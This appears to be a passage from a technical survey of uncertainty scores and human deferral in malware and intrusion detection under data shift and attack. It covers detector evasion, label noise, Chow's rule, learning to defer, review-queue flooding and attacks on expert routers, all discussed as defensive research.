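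The span also depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose a two-class filter gives a file a logit gap of 3, which an attacker can move to anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5. The entropy then ranges from 0.475 to 0.061 nats, a span of 0.415. If the developer divides all logits by 3, the attacker can reach gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, and the span shrinks to 0.188. As with temperature scaling, the order of the files stays the same, with or without an attack. Dividing by a large enough number brings the span arbitrarily close to zero without making the filter any more robust.

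This scale effect may account for part of the results on CIFAR-10. Rank correlations calculated from Ledda and colleagues' tables for the 14 reliable networks show that a narrow span is more closely associated with under-confidence on clean images (0.84) than with accuracy under attack (0.44). The network with the narrowest span has the third-lowest accuracy under attack and is the most under-confident. Fourteen networks are too few for a firm conclusion, and under-confidence may protect the score in some cases, but the span alone is not enough to tell real protection from a compressed scale.

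Some training methods appear in both studies. The network by Cui and colleagues, trained with the method that Sournac and colleagues call IKL-AT, has the second-narrowest span of the 14, but IKL-AT ranks errors worse than plain adversarial training in the benchmark. The network by Engstrom and colleagues uses plain adversarial training and has the second-widest span, although that method ranks errors best or nearly best in the benchmark. The networks in the two studies differ in architecture and training data, so this is not a controlled comparison. Determining how much protection the narrow spans provide would require both measurements on the same set of networks, along with an attack that tries to reverse the ranking.

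### More cases for review

Under-confidence is a problem even when nobody attacks. The CIFAR-10 network with the narrowest span is right on 86% of images, but its average confidence is only about 47%. At least half of its images must therefore fall below a confidence cut-off of 90%, and a system with that cut-off would send them all to a person. As with robust conformal sets, allowing for attacks means that people must review more ordinary cases.

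If a two-class filter matches the earlier theory and an attacker can move its output by 15 percentage points in either direction, adversarial training keeps its output at or below 85% for every unaltered file, even files whose features always go with the same label. A cut-off of 90% would then refer every unaltered file to a human.

The operator can shorten the review queue by lowering the confidence threshold or recalibrating the filter on clean files. However, recalibration also spreads the scores out again, which lets an attacker push a doubtful file back to high confidence. If the operator sets the threshold to match review capacity, under-confidence does not lengthen the queue, and the queue's value depends on whether it contains the filter's errors.

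Even with adversarial training, an attack sends more inputs to human reviewers if the operator insists on a low error rate. In one comparison, Sournac and colleagues allowed a risk of 5% under AutoAttack. The network trained by TRADES with AWP could decide only 26% of the images, and the one trained by IKL-AT only 23%, which leaves about three-quarters for human reviewers.

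## Malware and intrusion data: changing threats, disputed labels and evasion

Most of the experiments so far used images with reliable labels. In malware detection, by contrast, programs change from month to month, experts disagree about some labels, and attackers supply part of the input. In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) tested Android malware detectors on apps from another source, later apps, and apps modified to evade detection. The detectors are now old, but few studies have run all three tests on the same models.

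### Twenty-four Android detectors

Li and colleagues combined four neural networks with six ways of producing probabilities. DeepDrebin uses a list of features that an app has or lacks, such as permissions. MultimodalNN uses five kinds of features, including text strings and counts of low-level instructions. DeepDroid uses the sequence of instructions in the app's code, and Droidetec uses the sequence of calls to system functions. The six methods were the network's ordinary output, temperature scaling, dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, a weighted ensemble, and variational Bayesian inference (VBI), which draws the network's weights from a distribution learned in training.

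Most of the tests used detectors trained on the Drebin dataset, which has 5,560 malicious and 42,333 harmless apps from before 2013. The test on later apps used detectors trained on apps from 2014. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on malicious apps and on harmless ones.

| Test | Result for the 24 detectors |
|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | Accuracy of 98.2% to 99.4% |
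| Another source (VirusShare, 2013) | Accuracy of 52.9% to 82.7% |
| Later apps (2015 and 2016) | Balanced accuracy falls over time; about 80% for the most robust detector |
| Mimicry attack, malware only | Accuracy of 64.6% to 96.2% |
| Strongest attack, malware only | Accuracy of 0% for 12 detectors and 66.0% to 93.6% for the other 12 |

The drop on VirusShare is partly due to a different mix of apps. About 12% of the Drebin apps are malicious, compared with 97% of those from VirusShare, so accuracy on VirusShare is almost the same as the share of malware caught. The published figures imply that DeepDrebin's ordinary version caught about 63% of the VirusShare malware, down from 96% on the original source. With VBI, DeepDrebin caught about 82% of the VirusShare malware. But VBI lowered MultimodalNN's accuracy on VirusShare from 69.0% to 58.2%.

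The expected calibration error also rose, from at most 0.015 on the original source to at least 0.21 on VirusShare. To see whether uncertainty was still useful, Li and colleagues discarded the predictions with the highest entropy and measured accuracy on the rest. This improved accuracy little for the ordinary networks, which gave many apps an entropy of zero, but much more for DeepDrebin with VBI or dropout.

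The benefit was smaller on later apps. Ensembles improved balanced accuracy for the first few months, but the advantage then faded. Most detectors assigned low entropy to most apps even as they made more errors. MultimodalNN with VBI had the best balanced accuracy when it classified every app, but accepting only apps below an entropy threshold removed this advantage, because much of the malware it recognised had high entropy. The accepted apps included these detections only when the threshold approached 0.9 bits, close to the maximum of 1. Li and colleagues state in their abstract that uncertainty helps when data shift, but they report in their detailed findings that the detectors could not cope effectively with change over time.

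For the evasion tests, the researchers trained a substitute for DeepDrebin, altered 1,100 malicious apps to fool it, and ran them through all 24 detectors. The strongest attack, which combines several gradient-based searches, fooled all twelve versions of DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN on every app. For ten of the twelve, the average log loss was 33.22. In bits, this corresponds to a malware probability of one in ten billion, probably the smallest value the evaluation code allowed. With temperature scaling, the typical probability was still only about 0.8% for DeepDrebin and 0.2% for MultimodalNN. A probability of 0.8% means an entropy of about 0.065 bits, so any practical uncertainty threshold would have let these apps through. The attackers had no access to the real detectors and did not try to lower the uncertainty.

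DeepDroid and Droidetec did better because they use features that the attack did not target. This supports using varied features, but it does not show that either detector would resist an attack designed for it. Li and colleagues had no effective way to produce such attacks.

### Comparing a new file with past ones

Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, judges a prediction by comparing the new file with earlier files of the predicted class. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed a faster version called Transcendent. With its simplest variant, the procedure is as follows:

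1. Hold back some labelled files and train the classifier on the rest.
2. Give each held-back file a nonconformity score, which is high if the file fits its class badly. For the linear Android classifier Drebin, files close to the decision boundary get the highest scores.
3. Classify the new file and compute its score $\alpha^*$ for the predicted class.
4. Compute its credibility, the share of held-back files in that class that fit no better than the new one:

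$$p=\frac{\text{number of held-back files in the class with }\alpha\ge\alpha^*}{\text{number of held-back files in the class}}$$

5. Accept the prediction if $p$ reaches the threshold for that class. Otherwise, quarantine the file.

Suppose the classifier labels a new app harmless, but only 6 of 200 held-back harmless apps are at least as close to the decision boundary. The app's credibility is 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the filter quarantines the app. If the app's author alters it until it is further from the boundary than 150 of the 200, its credibility rises to 0.75 and the filter accepts it.

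The method uses these scores from conformal prediction but does not keep its coverage guarantee. Barbero and colleagues instead interpret low credibility as a sign that the new file comes from a different distribution than the old ones.

A random search sets one threshold for each class. Among the combinations that reject fewer than 15% of the held-back files, it picks the one with the highest F1 (which reflects both missed malware and false alarms) on the held-back files that are accepted. The search uses labels only for old files.

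The original Transcend retrains the classifier once for every training file, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on Barbero and colleagues' data. Their inductive version holds back one part of the data and took 11.5 hours. Their cross-conformal version splits the data into ten parts, holds back each in turn, and accepts a prediction if more than half of the ten resulting models accept it. A third version approximates the original by leaving out groups of files.

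Training used Android apps from 2014, and testing used apps from 2015 to 2018. The table summarises F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the 48 test months.

| Version | All apps | Apps accepted by credibility | Apps accepted by output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate original | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.531 |
| Inductive | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.388 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.532 |

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in less than a year. With rejection, the first two versions kept F1 on accepted apps above 0.8 for two years, but they rejected an average of 26 apps a day. This was roughly a fifth of all apps, and the share grew as the model aged.

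Barbero and colleagues also report an F1 of zero on the apps rejected by these two versions, which means that none of those apps was malware that the classifier had correctly detected. They conclude that the classifier would have misclassified every rejected app, but this does not follow, because F1 does not count harmless apps that were correctly labelled.

The results also held for Windows programs from 2017. When unfamiliar malware surged in one month, Transcendent rejected more files and made no additional errors, while rejection by output probability failed. Rejection by output probability worked much better on PDF files collected over five weeks in 2012, presumably because the files changed little in that time.

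The 2017 evaluation of Transcend was easier than these tests. Jordaney and colleagues simulated change by training on one Android collection and testing on another. Barbero and colleagues measured how much the feature distributions of training and test malware differed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 697 for the 2017 data and averaged 190 for their own data, which came from one repository. A filter can detect a change of source more easily than the gradual change that occurs in use. Li and colleagues' test on VirusShare may have the same problem.

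Credibility's advantage over output probability is partly puzzling, because Drebin's credibility ranks apps within a predicted class in the same order as their distance from the decision boundary. It therefore adds no information about which of two detections is more doubtful. The advantage probably comes from comparing each app only with its own class and from the choice of thresholds. Newer results support this explanation.

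### Newer apps and monthly retraining

The benchmark by Herzog and colleagues, cited earlier for its figures on overconfident errors, covers 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained ten classifiers, plus four versions of Transcendent, on the apps from 2021. Each month they retrained the models with labels for 400 of the new apps, chosen mainly because the models' predictions for them were uncertain. Two of the classifiers had two confidence scores each, so the comparison covers 16 scores.

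Over the last 30 months, average F1 ranged from 26.8% to 43.5%. It declined for every method, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month, despite the retraining. The 400 most uncertain apps in a month accounted for between 17.2% and 30.6% of that month's errors, compared with 11.7% for a random selection of the same size. In 13 of the 16 cases, the uncertainty score also became worse at separating errors from correct predictions.

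When Herzog and colleagues removed uncertain apps using a threshold set from earlier months, F1 on the accepted apps fell for 9 of the 16 scores.

| Classifier and score | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Errors among the 400 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, which learns when to reject | 43.5% | 43.6% | 30.6% |
| DeepDrebin, softmax | 38.5% | 31.1% | 30.3% |
| DeepDrebin, cross-conformal | 38.4% | 45.4% | 26.7% |
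| HCC, softmax | 39.1% | 25.8% | 27.4% |
| HCC, comparison with similar training apps | 39.1% | 43.2% | 17.2% |
| Drebin, distance from the boundary | 30.4% | 23.1% | 29.7% |
| Drebin, cross-conformal | 32.2% | 38.2% | 27.2% |

Rejection can lower F1 even when the error rate is higher among the rejected apps than among the rest. In a hypothetical month, 400 of 4,000 apps are malicious, and the filter refers 400 of the 4,000 to analysts.

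| | All 4,000 apps | 3,600 accepted apps |
|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 150 | 70 |
| Malware missed | 250 | 190 |
| False alarms | 70 | 40 |
| Error rate | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| F1 | 48.4% | 37.8% |

The referred apps include 90 of the 320 errors, but also 80 correct detections. The filter assigned high uncertainty to much of the malware it detected and low uncertainty to much of the malware it missed, as did MultimodalNN with VBI. Analysts would probably confirm most of the 80 detections, so F1 on accepted apps does not measure how well the filter and analysts perform together.

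Credibility reduces this loss because it compares a detection only with earlier malware. A detection close to the boundary may still be typical of malware and so get moderate credibility. This would explain why the conformal versions raised F1 on accepted apps by 6 to 7 points, while Drebin's distance score lowered it by 7 points. Overall, Drebin's distance score and its cross-conformal version ranked errors almost equally well. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the conformal versions also selected different apps for labelling.

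The decline looks much more severe on some datasets than on others. Herzog and colleagues tested some of the same methods on three older collections, where F1 was much higher and mostly stable or rising. The score can still get worse at identifying errors when F1 doesn't fall. On one of these collections, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while its AUROC for errors fell from 0.76 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

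### Network intrusion detection

Intrusion detectors classify network traffic, which also changes over time, and a missed attack can do great harm. Barbero and colleagues suggest adjusting the cross-conformal vote to account for that harm. If seven of the ten models have to accept a prediction instead of six, the system rejects more cases and lets fewer errors through. An operator can change this threshold without retraining. But when Barbero and colleagues required all ten models to agree in their Android test, the system eventually rejected every app.

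Rejected traffic needs labels before it can improve the detector. Barbero and colleagues cite INSOMNIA, by Andresini and colleagues (2021), as showing that learning from partly labelled data can reduce the labelling work in intrusion detection. This does not mean that the confidence scores carry over from malware to network traffic. Herzog and colleagues say that their findings still need testing beyond Android malware with Drebin's features.

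### When false alarms must be very rare

Some filters have to block files automatically with almost no false alarms. In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that harmless files on a network outnumber malicious ones by 80 to 1. At that ratio, a filter that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files produces as many false alarms as correct detections.

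Nguyen and colleagues used uncertainty to adjust the malware score instead of sending files to a person. If $\hat y$ is the ensemble's average malware probability, their simplest adjusted score is

$$\hat y_{\text{adj}}=\hat y+a\,I+b\,E,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $E$ the expected entropy. They chose the weights $a$ and $b$ on validation data to catch as much malware as possible within the limit on false alarms.

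The main test used 20 million Windows files and a target false-positive rate of 0.001%, which allows 28 false alarms on the 2.8 million harmless test files. An ensemble of five neural networks with an ordinary threshold caught 80.2% of the malware and raised 12 false alarms. With the adjustment, it caught 80.5% and raised 15, a gain of about 3,300 malicious files for three more false alarms. Both versions stayed well within the limit, so some of the gain may come simply from flagging more files. Averaging the networks helped much more, raising detection from an expected 69% for a single network to 80% at an actual false-positive rate of 0.001%.

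The adjustment was more useful for an ensemble of decision trees with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. The ordinary threshold produced a rate of 0.149%. A version of the adjustment with exponential terms lowered the rate to 0.097% and raised detection from 52.6% to 53.4%.

The researchers fixed the threshold before looking at the test data, which makes these figures realistic in one important respect. Earlier studies chose it using the test files, which an operator cannot do. Nguyen and colleagues found that choosing it this way could change the reported detection rate by more than 30% in relative terms.

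In a second dataset, two of three models tended to be more uncertain about malware from families absent from the training data than about malware from known families. But only 363 of the 200,000 test files belonged to new families. Even if all 363 were among the 2,000 most uncertain files, about 82% of the files an analyst checked in that group would not be from new families.

### Disputed labels

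All these studies need labels for large numbers of files, and most take them from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with dozens of antivirus engines. The engines often disagree. *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2020) surveys 115 papers that use VirusTotal and identifies the common ways of turning the verdicts into one label. Researchers usually count how many engines flag the file and label it malicious if the count reaches a threshold. If 5 of 70 engines flag a file, it is malicious under a threshold of 4 and benign under a threshold of 10.

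The studies in this section use different detection thresholds. Herzog and colleagues required two detections for their main dataset and Li and colleagues required four, while Barbero and colleagues used data with thresholds of five for PDF files and 40 for Windows programs. *Maat* (2020) notes that there is no standard procedure, and that the meaning of a fixed threshold can change when VirusTotal adds or removes engines. Simple thresholds may still be good enough if researchers choose them carefully. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that they can label apps accurately, although their performance fluctuates.

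The labelling rule affects how much task noise a filter appears to face. Suppose a malware author releases many variants of one program that differ in their code but have identical values for the filter's features. Each of 70 engines has a 6% chance of recognising each variant, independently of the others. If the rule requires at least four detections, 61% of the variants are labelled malicious. A filter perfectly calibrated to these labels would give each variant a 61% probability of being malware, with an entropy of 0.668 nats. If the rule requires ten, only 0.9% are labelled malicious, and the entropy is 0.050 nats. Since all the variants are malicious, the filter should be certain that they are malware, but it is unsure under the first rule and confidently wrong under the second. Real engines are not independent, but their disagreement can have the same effect.

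Verdicts also change as engines begin to detect a file. If 2 engines flag an app on its first day and 12 do a month later, its label under a four-engine threshold depends on the scan date. For *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected daily verdicts on more than 14,000 files for a year to measure such changes.

Further work could remove some of this noise, depending on its source:

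- **Early verdicts.** Scanning the file again later can correct a label that changed because the engines needed time to recognise it. The operator cannot always wait that long before deciding.
- **Engine errors.** An analyst who takes the program apart can often settle whether it is harmful, whatever the engines say. This corrects the label, and enough corrected labels would improve the filter.
- **Missing context.** Barbero and colleagues point out that a request to read the phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app. A new feature that records the purpose of the app could separate the two.
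- **Unclear definitions.** Experts may agree on what an aggressive advertising program does but disagree on whether to call it malware. More analysis cannot settle this, so the operator has to adopt a policy.

If harmless and malicious programs share all the measured features, correcting labels does not remove the uncertainty either, whether or not attackers created the overlap. More training data labeled by the same rule would not help in any of these cases, so an analyst cannot tell from a filter's aleatoric score which one applies.

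Researchers often remove disputed files from their tests, so the tests show little about how filters handle them. A filter in use has to classify such files or send them to someone. Li and colleagues counted an app as harmless only if no engine flagged it and discarded apps with one to three detections, which removed 469 of about 13,200 VirusShare apps. Their study also left out aleatoric uncertainty. Herzog and colleagues excluded apps with exactly one detection from their main dataset.

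### Attacks that the data do not identify

Testing a filter on dated samples measures how well it copes with change but does not reveal why the change happened. Malware authors rewrite their programs to avoid detection while legitimate developers update theirs, and a dataset contains only the resulting programs. Barbero and colleagues found that as their classifier's performance without rejection got worse, their system rejected a growing share of malware but a fairly stable share of harmless apps. They conclude that changes in malware caused most of the decline. Some of those changes were presumably deliberate evasion, but the data do not show which apps were affected.

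Simulated attacks may differ from those that real malware authors use. Li and colleagues knew exactly which apps they had altered, but they chose the attacks themselves. Their experiment shows that an attack can make a detector confidently wrong, but not how often this happens in practice.

Successful attacks are also the hardest to find in the data. If a new malicious program fools both the filter and all the antivirus engines, it is labelled harmless and the filter's confident verdict counts as correct. A better filter that flags the program is marked as raising a false alarm. Suppose a month's data contain 1,000 malicious files, of which 50 have fooled every engine. A filter that catches 700 of the other 950 and none of the 50 has a measured detection rate of 73.7%, although the true rate is 70%. The 50 mistakes are counted as correct verdicts, so they do not lower the filter's AUROC for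 errors or its calibration score, even if the filter was highly confident.

Labeling errors matter most when few false alarms are permitted. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the ensemble raised 12 false alarms among 2.8 million files labeled harmless, so the result would change noticeably if a few of those 12 were actually malicious. Rescanning the dataset a year later would reveal some of them, and an analyst could examine all 12 by hand. Malware that the ensemble also classified as harmless is harder to find, because it could be anywhere among the other 2.8 million files.

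## Deferral rules when an attacker can influence what is deferred

Whether a doubtful file should go to an analyst depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much work a review takes and how often the analyst would be right. The malware filters tested above mostly referred their most uncertain files without accounting for harm or workload. Rules that account for both can make better use of analysts' time, but they need accurate probabilities, which an attacker can distort.

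### Chow's rule

Suppose again that blocking a harmless file costs 1 and running malware costs 20. If a file has probability $p$ of being malware, allowing it has an expected cost of $20p$ and blocking it $1-p$. A review costs $c$ and, for now, always gives the right answer. The operator should pick the cheapest of the three, and therefore defer when

$$\min(20p,\;1-p) > c.$$

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rejection rule for pattern recognition. In its simplest form, each error has a loss of 1, each deferral has a loss of $c$, and the system defers when its highest class probability is below $1-c$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* notes that developers can apply the rule by using the classifier's estimated probabilities in place of the true ones.

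With $c=0.2$, the operator allows files with a malware probability below 1%, blocks those above 80% and defers the rest. The ransomware file at 45% goes to the analyst because its expected loss is 9 if allowed and 0.55 if blocked, both above $c$. A threshold on entropy would defer different files. Chow's rule defers a file at 1.5% and blocks one at 85%, even though the blocked file has higher entropy (0.423 nats, compared with 0.078).

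Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the cut-off. Suppose an operator who refers files with an error probability above 10% lowers the cut-off to 8%, and referrals rise from 5% to 7% of all files. The additional 2% have error probabilities of about 9%, so classifying them automatically would have produced errors on about 0.18% of all files. Repeating this calculation for successively lower cut-offs and adding the results gives the filter's error rate without any labels, provided the probabilities are right. If an over-confidence attack lowers the ransomware's malware probability from 45% to 0.5%, the calculated expected loss from allowing it falls from 9 to 0.1. The filter then lets the file run, and the estimated error rate falls as well.

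The rule also uses the same review cost $c$ however many files are reviewed. When analysts are fully occupied, reviewing one file means skipping another, so the cost of a review includes any harm that reviewing the skipped file would have prevented. An attacker can raise that cost by filling the queue, without altering the files already in it.

### Learning to defer

Analysts are better at some files than at others, which a constant $c$ ignores. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier that also models when the expert is likely to be right. If all errors cost the same and consulting the expert is free, the best rule is to defer when

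$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)\;\le\;P(M=Y\mid x),$$

where $Y$ is the true label and $M$ the expert's answer. A filter that is 70% sure of malware should defer to an analyst who is right about 90% of such files, but not to one who is right about 60%.

The training data must include the expert's answers as well as the true labels. The network gets one extra output, for deferral, and training minimises

$$-\ln q_Y(x)\;-\;\mathbf 1[M=Y]\,\ln q_{\text{defer}}(x),$$

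where the $q$ are softmax probabilities over the classes and the deferral option. The first term rewards the correct label, and the second rewards deferral whenever the expert was right. With unlimited data, the outputs become proportional to the class probabilities and to the expert's chance of being right. For the file above, the proportions are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, which give outputs of 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the system defers. With the 60% analyst they are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system predicts malware.

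A developer could instead train the classifier alone, train a second model to predict the expert's accuracy, and defer when that prediction exceeds the classifier's confidence. Training the classifier and the deferral rule jointly helps when data are scarce or the model is simple, because the classifier can concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who knew five of the ten classes and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, the classifier and expert together were 70.1% accurate after joint training and 62.3% accurate after separate training.

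They also simulated a more realistic expert by drawing answers from the labels that about fifty crowdworkers had given each image. This expert was right 95.2% of the time. Joint training raised the combined accuracy from 95.1% to 96.3%, but it also raised the share of images deferred from 21% to 48%. The training loss included no penalty for the extra human work.

In a test on 24,783 tweets, deferral widened the gap in wrongful flagging between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often, by 22.6 percentage points. The simulated expert was equally accurate on both groups and had a gap of 3 points. When the system deferred by comparing confidences, the combined system's gap was 44.9 points. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unequal errors across groups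 and over-reliance on imperfect experts among the risks of deferral.

### What a reviewer can add

If half the files with certain features are malicious, no one who sees only those features can be right more than half the time on average. To do better, a human reviewer needs information or skill that the filter lacks. Mozannar and Sontag's model allows for this by giving the expert additional data.

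Whether such data help depends on the source of the uncertainty. An analyst can often settle whether a packed file is harmful, but not whether an aggressive advertising program counts as malware, which is one of the disputed labels discussed earlier. A manipulated file can be easier to judge than either, because its author changed the features the filter measures but not what the program does. An analyst who runs it may see it start to encrypt documents.

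The uncertainty score cannot reliably separate these cases, for the reasons given in the theory section. A learned deferral rule avoids part of the problem because it only has to estimate, from past reviews, how often analysts are right about files with given features. But if the past files with those features were mostly disputed advertising programs, which analysts labelled correctly 60% of the time, the rule will seldom defer similar files. An attacker can then give ransomware the same features to keep it away from analysts who would have recognised it at once.

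Even a fairly accurate analyst may not be worth consulting when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Suppose an analyst catches 90% of malware and correctly clears 95% of harmless files. For the file with a 45% chance of being ransomware, following the analyst's verdict has an expected loss of 0.93, while blocking the file without review has an expected loss of 0.55. After the analyst calls the file harmless, there is still a 7.9% chance that it is malware, and blocking has the lower expected loss whenever that chance is above 4.8%. If a review adds 0.2 to the loss, deferring this file is worthwhile only if the analyst catches over 96% of malware.

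### A flooded review queue

A hypothetical filter defers 400 files a day, 40 of them malicious, to analysts who can review 500 and always reach the right verdict. An attacker submits 2,000 harmless files altered to make the filter uncertain, so the queue grows to 2,400. If the analysts pick 500 at random, they review about 21% of the queue, including about 8 of the 40 malicious files and 417 of the attacker's harmless ones. If the operator releases the rest, about 32 malicious files get through.

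With $A$ added files, the expected number of missed malicious files is

$$40\left(1-\frac{500}{400+A}\right)\qquad\text{for } A\ge 100.$$

The first 100 added files do no harm because the analysts can review 100 extra files a day. Adding 500 files causes 18 misses and adding 2,000 causes 32, so the attacker gains less from each additional file. If the operator holds the 1,900 files left unreviewed in the larger case instead of releasing them, the analysts need 19 days to clear the backlog.

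Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe a similar attack on an app store. Their systems use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to the input could alter the prediction. When it fails, the system abstains and uses a fallback, such as manual review. If a share $a$ of inputs needs the fallback, the average cost per input is

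$$c_{\text{total}}=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

They estimate that a human takes about a thousand times as long as the model. If costs follow the same ratio, raising the abstention rate from 1% to 50% multiplies the average cost by about 46.

Their attacker corrupts the training data. In one experiment, they enlarged the training set by 1% with images of handwritten digits, each with a small white square in the corner and a random label. For an adversarially trained network, the share of predictions the certifier could prove robust fell from 92.3% to 15.7% on images with the square. On ordinary images it fell from 92.1% to 91.5%, so an operator who tested the network on those would hardly have noticed.

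The attack did not always cause abstentions. One network, trained specifically for certification, still received certificates on 93.6% of images with the square. But networks trained this way correctly classified only 8.8% of such images on average, so the attack must often have produced certified wrong labels instead of extra reviews.

#### Ways to respond

The table compares several ways the operator of the invented filter could respond to the flood. It uses the earlier costs of 20 for each malicious file let through and 1 for each harmless file blocked, and counts only the original 400 files. The filter's own label is assumed to be right for 70% of the malicious files and 70% of the harmless files among them.

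| Response | Malicious files let through | Harmless files blocked | Cost of errors | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 500 at random, release the rest | 32 | 0 | 633 | Users who run the malware |
| Review 500 at random, block the rest | 0 | 285 | 285 | Legitimate senders and their users |
| Raise the threshold until only 500 files qualify | 12 | 108 | 348 | Both groups |
| Accept five files per sender, review 500 at random, release the rest | 18 | 0 | 356 | Users, and senders with many files |
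| Run extra automated analysis that settles 80% of the queue | 0 | 0 | 0 | The operator, and senders who wait longer |

Blocking unreviewed files by default does less harm than releasing them whenever a malicious file does more than nine times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. But it also helps any attacker who wants to disrupt the service. Lorenz and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a login system that refuses access when its prediction is uncertain, which protects accounts but locks out their owners.

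Raising the uncertainty threshold would reduce an accidental surge in deferrals, but here the attacker chooses the added files' scores. If those files are the most uncertain in the queue, they take up all 500 reviews, and the original 400 files get whichever label the filter scores highest. The figures in the table are for this case.

Random sampling alone is a partial defence. If analysts always review the most uncertain files first, or the earliest arrivals, an attacker can fill every review slot with other files, and analysts miss all 40 malicious ones. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) treats alert auditing as a game because attackers adapt to the auditor's policy. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) found that choosing a strict priority order before the number of alerts is known can significantly raise the defender's losses.

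Analysts can also sample from groups of similar files. If the attacker's 2,000 files are near copies, checking 50 of them leaves enough time for all 400 original files. But a single malicious file hidden among the copies has a 97.5% chance of being left out of the sample.

**Limits per sender** are less effective when attackers can easily get accounts. The table assumes that the attacker has 100 accounts, which reduces the flood to 500 files. With one account the attack would do no harm, and with 400 the limit would have no effect. The limit would also hinder legitimate companies that submit many files. The operator could exempt established senders, but this would make their accounts more attractive to steal.

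**Extra automated analysis** has to resolve at least 1,900 of the 2,400 files, or 79%, to bring the queue within capacity. Running the whole queue takes 200 machine-hours at five minutes in a sandbox per file. Attackers can make the analysis less effective by writing programs whose behaviour in a sandbox is inconclusive.

### Attacks on the choice of expert

A deferral system with several experts also has to choose among them, and an attacker can try to influence that choice. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which the developer first trains a classifier and a set of experts, then trains a router. For every input, the router scores the classifier and each expert, then sends the input to the highest scorer.

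The attacks target only the router and change the input within a fixed perturbation budget. An untargeted attack maximises the router's training loss, so that cases go to experts who are likely to be wrong. A targeted attack raises a chosen expert's score. For instance, a specialist paid per case might collude with an attacker to receive more cases.

The study assumes that the altered input does not change the classifier's or the experts' answers. This is reasonable for a person looking at a slightly changed image but less so for a neural network. Montreuil and colleagues argue that developers can defend each decision-maker separately beforehand.

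Their defence, SARD, trains the router with this loss for each possible choice $j$:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\rho},x,j\right)+\nu\max_{x'}\big\|\Delta_j(x')-\Delta_j(x)\big\|.$$

Here $r$ stands for the router's scores, and $\Delta_j$ lists the gaps between the score of $j$ and the other scores. The first term rewards a good choice on the original input. The second penalises the router if any alteration $x'$ within the budget can change those gaps much. The constants $\rho$ and $\nu$ set the balance. Each choice is weighted by the combined cost of the alternatives, so the router learns most from choices whose alternatives have high costs.

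Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a router that nearly minimises this loss also nearly minimises the worst-case deferral loss. The theorem does not establish how low the worst-case loss can get or certify individual decisions.

The main experiment, on CIFAR-100, used three simulated experts, each right 94% of the time on its assigned classes. The third expert was assigned only a few classes, and the attacker knew this. The table compares SARD with an earlier method by Mao and colleagues.

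| Accuracy | No attack | Untargeted attack | Towards expert 1 | Towards expert 2 | Towards expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |

SARD is 5.8 points less accurate than the earlier method when nobody attacks. It makes fewer errors overall only if at least 15% of inputs carry the untargeted attack, or at least 10% carry the attack aimed at the weakest expert. An operator may still prefer SARD at lower attack rates if the errors an attacker causes do more damage than other errors.

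On two other tasks, using SARD reduced performance less when there was no attack. In predicting house prices, both methods had an error of 0.17 without an attack. An attack that sent cases to the weakest expert raised the error to 0.41 for the earlier method and 0.18 for SARD. In object detection, the untargeted attack lowered a standard accuracy score from 44.4 to 9.7 for the earlier method and from 43.9 to 39.0 for SARD.

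Montreuil and colleagues mention overloaded experts as a threat, but their tests do not measure overload because the simulated experts answer any number of cases equally well. If one expert were always right, an attack that sent every image to that expert would raise the measured accuracy, while in practice it would fill the expert's queue.

### People who alter their features to be accepted

A job applicant who exaggerates on a CV and a malware author who disguises a file both want to be accepted, and both weigh the benefit against the effort. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies how such people react when a classifier may abstain. The operator first announces the classifier and the abstention rule. Each person then decides whether to change the feature the classifier sees, but changing it does not alter their true label. Acceptance is worth 1 to them, while rejection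 and abstention are worth nothing.

The operator's loss with the best abstention rule is never higher than without abstention, because never abstaining is one of the available rules. Alkarmi and colleagues also show that, for classifiers that rank people sensibly, an operator who expects manipulation should abstain at least as much as one who does not.

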